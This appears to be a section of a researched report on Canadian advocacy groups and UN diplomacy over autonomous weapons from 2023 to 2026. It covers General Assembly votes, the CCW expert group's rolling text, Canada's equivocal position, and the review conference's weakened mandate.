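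Mines Action Canada announced a parliamentary petition on 10 March 2023, according to its *Pages tagged "Killer Robots"*. The Green MP Elizabeth May presented what was probably the same petition to the House of Commons that October. According to her summary in the debate on openparliament.ca, the petitioners wanted Canada to prohibit the development, import and use of autonomous weapons at home, and to lead work on international rules through the General Assembly. May did not say how many people had signed. She thought the subject had never come up in the House, but Kennedy Stewart had asked about it in 2018. Her mistake suggests how little attention it had received there. Mines Action Canada had collected only 413 signatures for the older online petition by February 2023, almost ten years after the launch, against a goal of 1,000.

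The group also worked with engineering students at the University of Ottawa as the "client" for an introductory design course. From January to April 2025, the students converted commercial robots with pellet-firing turrets, sold as "Battle Bots", to peaceful uses, then wrote manifestos from the robots' point of view. Hunt, by then executive director, read from the manifestos to delegates in Geneva that September, and Mines Action Canada published the speech. One team had written that "the more we design machines to hurt, the more we become comfortable with harm". Hunt reported that the students unanimously opposed autonomous weapons, but they were completing an assignment for an organisation that campaigns against such weapons. She asked states to start negotiations and let them choose whether to do so in the CCW or elsewhere, a softer position than the campaign had taken in 2024.

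Ploughshares concentrated on policy. It sent its submission to the UN and took its case to Parliament, where Marijan told the Commons defence committee that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" of the international discussion. In her testimony, which openparliament.ca reproduces, she partly blamed a lack of resources and capacity at the foreign and defence departments. The two organisations wanted much the same thing but carried out none of these activities jointly.

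### The General Assembly

Because talks in the CCW had stalled, supporters of a treaty increasingly turned to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. Austria delivered a joint statement there for 70 states in 2022, with Canada's support, and then proposed a resolution in each of the next three years. Each resolution went to the First Committee before the full Assembly voted on it.

| Year and resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main result |
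|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 78/241 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024, 79/62 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025, 80/57 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | A call on the CCW to complete its draft elements |

Canada voted for the 2023 resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) does not list it among the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained. In 2025 Canada was not one of the 30 states that sponsored the text with Austria. In Geneva that September, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, and four more joined them in November. Canada was not among them.

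The large majorities overstate support for a treaty, because none of the resolutions started negotiations on one. In April 2025 the campaign counted just over 120 states in favour of a treaty, about 45 fewer than had voted for the 2024 resolution. Canada, for example, supported the resolutions without committing itself to a treaty. It welcomed the 2023 resolution partly because the text described the CCW's expert group, the forum the campaign wanted to leave, as the "central and unique forum" for the issue.

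The countries that abstained in 2024 included Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, none of which had opposed the resolution or abstained in 2023. Ukraine was at war with Russia and the others worried about being attacked next, so they may have become reluctant to limit weapons they expected to need.

The consultations, held in May 2025, were the first UN meeting in New York devoted to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots reports that 96 states attended, and it paid for 19 campaigners to go, including some from Canada. Participants could discuss human rights and ethics, which the Geneva talks had largely left aside in favour of humanitarian law. But the resolution that followed sent the matter back to the CCW, asking its members to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Marijan found the 2025 text "noticeably more muted" than the previous year's.

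In Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* that November, Marijan wrote that the CCW had helped states agree that they needed both prohibitions and regulations, but had "likely exhausted its usefulness" as a forum. She saw three ways forward, all uncertain. Governments could carry on in the CCW anyway, take the issue to another forum inside or outside the UN, or settle for a mix of voluntary commitments. She expected little from the UN's human rights bodies, because defence ministries "own" the agenda. She expected more from middle powers such as Canada, which have less invested in AI-enabled warfare and could help turn broad principles into commitments.

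The best result she could foresee for 2026 was a framework that keeps people legally and ethically responsible "even as their control grows thinner". This falls short of the control Ploughshares had asked for eighteen months earlier, and is close to the accountability that West thinks the law already provides.

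## The decisive year at the UN and in Ottawa, 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. At a review conference that November, states would have to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The Canadian groups therefore had less than a year to get Ottawa to take a side.

### The January consultation

Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, consults civil society every year on disarmament and arms control, usually in late spring or autumn. In 2026 it held the meeting in January, days after Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Davos that countries could no longer take the rules-based international order for granted. Branka Marijan and her fellow senior researcher Jessica West attended the meeting and described it in Project Ploughshares' quarterly journal.

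Jessica West reported wide agreement that arms control frameworks were eroding. She thought this gave middle powers such as Canada a chance to bring states together on practical measures, even where consensus was limited. Marijan was less encouraged. When another participant asked what had surprised her, she said the full urgency of the subject was "still not always immediately visible". She thought Canada would need more diplomats and specialists to have real influence, and was unsure the government recognised how many it needed. Neither researcher mentioned any commitment from officials on autonomous weapons.

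Ploughshares was also short of capacity. Its new director, Paul Heidebrecht, serves part-time for a transitional period of up to two years, an arrangement made possible by a donor's support. He is employed by Conrad Grebel University College in Waterloo, where he also runs a peace centre half-time. Heidebrecht acknowledged that leading Ploughshares normally takes more than a half-time position. He planned to concentrate on finances, governance and partnerships and leave the programmes to the staff, so the work on autonomous weapons still depended largely on Marijan, who also teaches at the University of Toronto. Heidebrecht knows Ottawa from directing Mennonite Central Committee Canada's office there.

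### When a person still approves the strike

Ploughshares was also addressing a problem that the proposed treaty might not solve. In its 2025 *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, it drew attention to decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person who formally makes the decision. Its examples were Lavender and Gospel, which Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza. Ploughshares objected that outsiders do not know how often operators reject these systems' recommendations, or whether operators understand them. It feared "rubber-stamping", where a person approves whatever the software proposes.

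In "The Autonomous Conductor?", which Project Ploughshares published online on 29 March 2026, Marijan explains how this can happen. The software combines data from drones and other sensors and offers the commander a few options, which makes it harder to think of others. People under time pressure tend to trust a machine's output. They also tend to act even when waiting would be wiser, a point Marijan takes from the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey. The commander still approves every strike but has made few of the choices that led to it. Marijan compares the commander to a conductor who stays on the podium while the tempo and the score increasingly come from elsewhere.

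She cites reports that some targeting decisions in Gaza took as little as 20 seconds. She also told Reevely that the Israeli military had gone from about 100 targets a year to 100 a day. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve a day's targets in just over half an hour. This is an extreme case, because the 20 seconds applied only to some decisions, but those approvals would still satisfy a rule that a human must approve each strike.

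Armies have reasons to want such software. Russia's Svod system, for example, is meant to give commanders and front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield, partly because Russian officers had been too slow to decide in individual engagements. Marijan accepts that armies want help handling large amounts of data, but asks whether they always need the extra speed. She also warns that networked systems are vulnerable to hacking and false data, and that responsibility is harder to assign when many units act on a machine's recommendations.

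The treaty campaign has no easy answer to this. Its definition of an autonomous weapon excludes software that leaves the final choice to a person, so neither its bans nor its rules would clearly apply. Ploughshares asked states for norms, regulations and training that would ensure "genuine human engagement", but did not propose a test for it, such as a minimum time for review. Broader talks on military AI are not going well either. Marijan reported that the United States and China were largely absent from a summit in Spain in February, and that the United States declined to sign the outcome document after endorsing the previous two.

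### Canada's position

Canada's defence AI strategy allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses of AI, but "applications involving lethal force must always retain the human in the loop". A defence department spokesperson told Reevely that a human can challenge biased data and answer for the decision. The requirement is much clearer than the 2017 wording, "appropriate human involvement", but it does not address Marijan's concern, since the officer with 20 seconds is also in the loop. The policy also covers only Canada's military, and a later government could change it.

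It is less clear what Canadian companies will do. Cohere, the country's leading AI developer, has been seeking defence contracts. When Reevely asked whether Cohere would insist on terms that keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, a spokesperson did not answer directly but said the company expected its government partners to follow their own legal and oversight systems. Clearpath had made a public pledge in 2014.

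Internationally, the government was still avoiding a commitment. Canada's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, praised the expert group's "incremental progress" and supported meaningful human control "where it is required" to uphold humanitarian law. It did not call for negotiations or say that the law on autonomous weapons had a gap, though it did suggest that states consider whether the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons was still adequate.

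Canada had been silent in Geneva in 2020. At the expert group's session there in March 2026, it made at least five statements and was about the tenth most active country, according to a count by the campaign's monitoring arm, Automated Decision Research, in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Canada's defence department also worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on a briefing about responsible procurement of military AI, which Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists among the side events.

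Craig Martin's *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* called Canada's ambiguity "understandable" but urged it to back negotiations on the group's draft, which closely matched Canada's stated views on human control and humanitarian law. Canada had also contributed papers on algorithmic bias and on how to build regulation around humanitarian law. The argument is good as far as the draft's content goes, but a government can agree with the rules in a draft and still not want them in a treaty, especially when its closest military ally opposes one.

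Mines Action Canada asked for action in Canada. On 4 June the government published a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which hardly mentioned weapons. Erin Hunt, responding for Mines Action Canada, welcomed the focus on civilian uses but argued that military AI would undermine the strategy's goal of increasing public trust. According to the strategy, 36 per cent of Canadians believed that AI was harmful to society and half saw it as a threat to humanity. Hunt expected news of AI-assisted targeting in Iran, where the bombing of a school killed more than 100 children, to increase this distrust. It is not clear that AI selected the school, and Hunt gave no evidence that people's views of military AI affect their use of civilian products.

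She asked for a national law against developing, producing or using autonomous weapons. Parliament could pass one without waiting for the talks in Geneva, and it would be harder to reverse than a defence strategy. But taken literally, her proposal would ban more than the campaign's treaty would, including automatic defences that protect ships from missiles.

Parliament was paying little attention to autonomous weapons. On 16 June, the House of Commons industry committee finished hearing evidence for its study of AI in strategic industries, including defence. Nello Giuliani, a student volunteer with Mines Action Canada, found that autonomous weapons came up only once. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2017 letter to Trudeau, told the committee that ethics and competitiveness in military AI were compatible and recommended regulating autonomous weapons.

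### The rolling text

The draft that Martin wanted Canada to support dated from 2024. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, assembled it from states' proposals and revised it as the talks went on, so diplomats called it the "rolling text". The group spent most of 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years.

By late August 2026 the draft contained much of what the campaign wanted. Bonnie Docherty praised its combination of prohibitions and regulations in Human Rights Watch's statement to the final session on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft included limits on the type of target and on the time, area, scale and number of attacks. Only a human could change the target or the mission, and someone had to be able to deactivate the weapon. Ploughshares and the campaign also wanted a ban on systems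 that target people, which the draft lacked, but Docherty thought that could wait for the negotiations. She urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it.

Support had grown quickly since the end of 2025, when 46 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Another 26 joined in March 2026, many of them through a statement by the African Group, and four more in September. Seventy of these 76 states were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Canada was not among the first 46, and Martin was still urging it to take a stand after the March session. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the 76 were willing to negotiate but had not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument.

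The text needed consensus, however, so a majority could not adopt it alone and the minority could weaken it. Belgium had warned in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The final session went much as Belgium had warned. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but Austria said "a few delegations" had brought many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

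In den Bosch nonetheless called the result "monumental". The United Nations' automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, includes his presentation the following week. He pointed out that all the parties had now agreed on a description of the weapons and on elements covering human judgment and control, risk reduction, and accountability. This is fairly close to the framework for responsibility that Marijan had hoped for in late 2025, though it was not binding. The group asked the review conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue, but it did not recommend negotiations. The 76 states had offered to negotiate on earlier, stronger versions.

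At the same meeting, Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would resolve nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, and hoped that the expert group would "remain a forum for discussions". Russia also wanted to restrict what NGOs could do in the CCW. According to another UN transcript, it accepted their participation in the preparatory meeting provided they kept to their specialities and did not accuse states.

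### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining was done in private. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear whether Canada was one of the 98.

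The most detailed account of the bargaining is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, an organisation that favours a treaty. By his account, the proposal changed as follows:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
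| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

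Supporters of a treaty had therefore given up the promise of a binding result before the argument over "negotiate" ended. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia also reportedly objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which would have written the two-tier approach into the mandate.

Two news agencies support the main points. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, who said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the work should take two years. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), from Reuters, confirms that states left open whether new measures would be binding. It reports that around 100 countries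 wanted binding rules, close to the campaign's figure.

Løvold is the only source for the deletion of "prohibitions and restrictions", which neither agency mentions. He blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline. The United States did oppose binding rules. According to Løvold, both countries weakened the text during the week, but only Russia refused the wording in the last hours. Reuters also attributes the weaker outcome to Russian opposition.

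The new mandate goes slightly beyond the old one. From 2023 the expert group could only "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, whereas states must now work on the instrument itself. They have not agreed what it is for, which matters more than whether they call their work negotiating or elaborating. That distinction may not matter much if delegations draft and bargain over a text. The instrument could become a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, and any party can block either. Thöni, the president, told AFP that the process should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This resembles the two-tier approach, but it was his interpretation and the mandate does not require it.

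### After the conference

Thöni called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology.

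Paul Hannon, the former head of Mines Action Canada, replied the same day in a comment under Løvold's article. He wrote that paths to a treaty still existed but "they do not lead through the CCW", because its idea of consensus gives every state a veto. His claim that the convention had achieved nothing of substance since 1995 is too harsh, because its parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, but they have not banned another weapon since blinding lasers. Marijan had reached much the same view of the CCW a year earlier, and the result gave both of them more reason to seek a treaty outside it.

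The General Assembly is the obvious alternative. It had taken up the issue again before the review conference, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records. The vote took place by the end of October, so it was presumably in the First Committee, which would mean seven more votes in favour than the year before. As with the earlier resolutions, many more states voted in favour than support a treaty. The campaign counted only 98 states for a binding instrument in Geneva, although some of the difference comes from countries outside the CCW.
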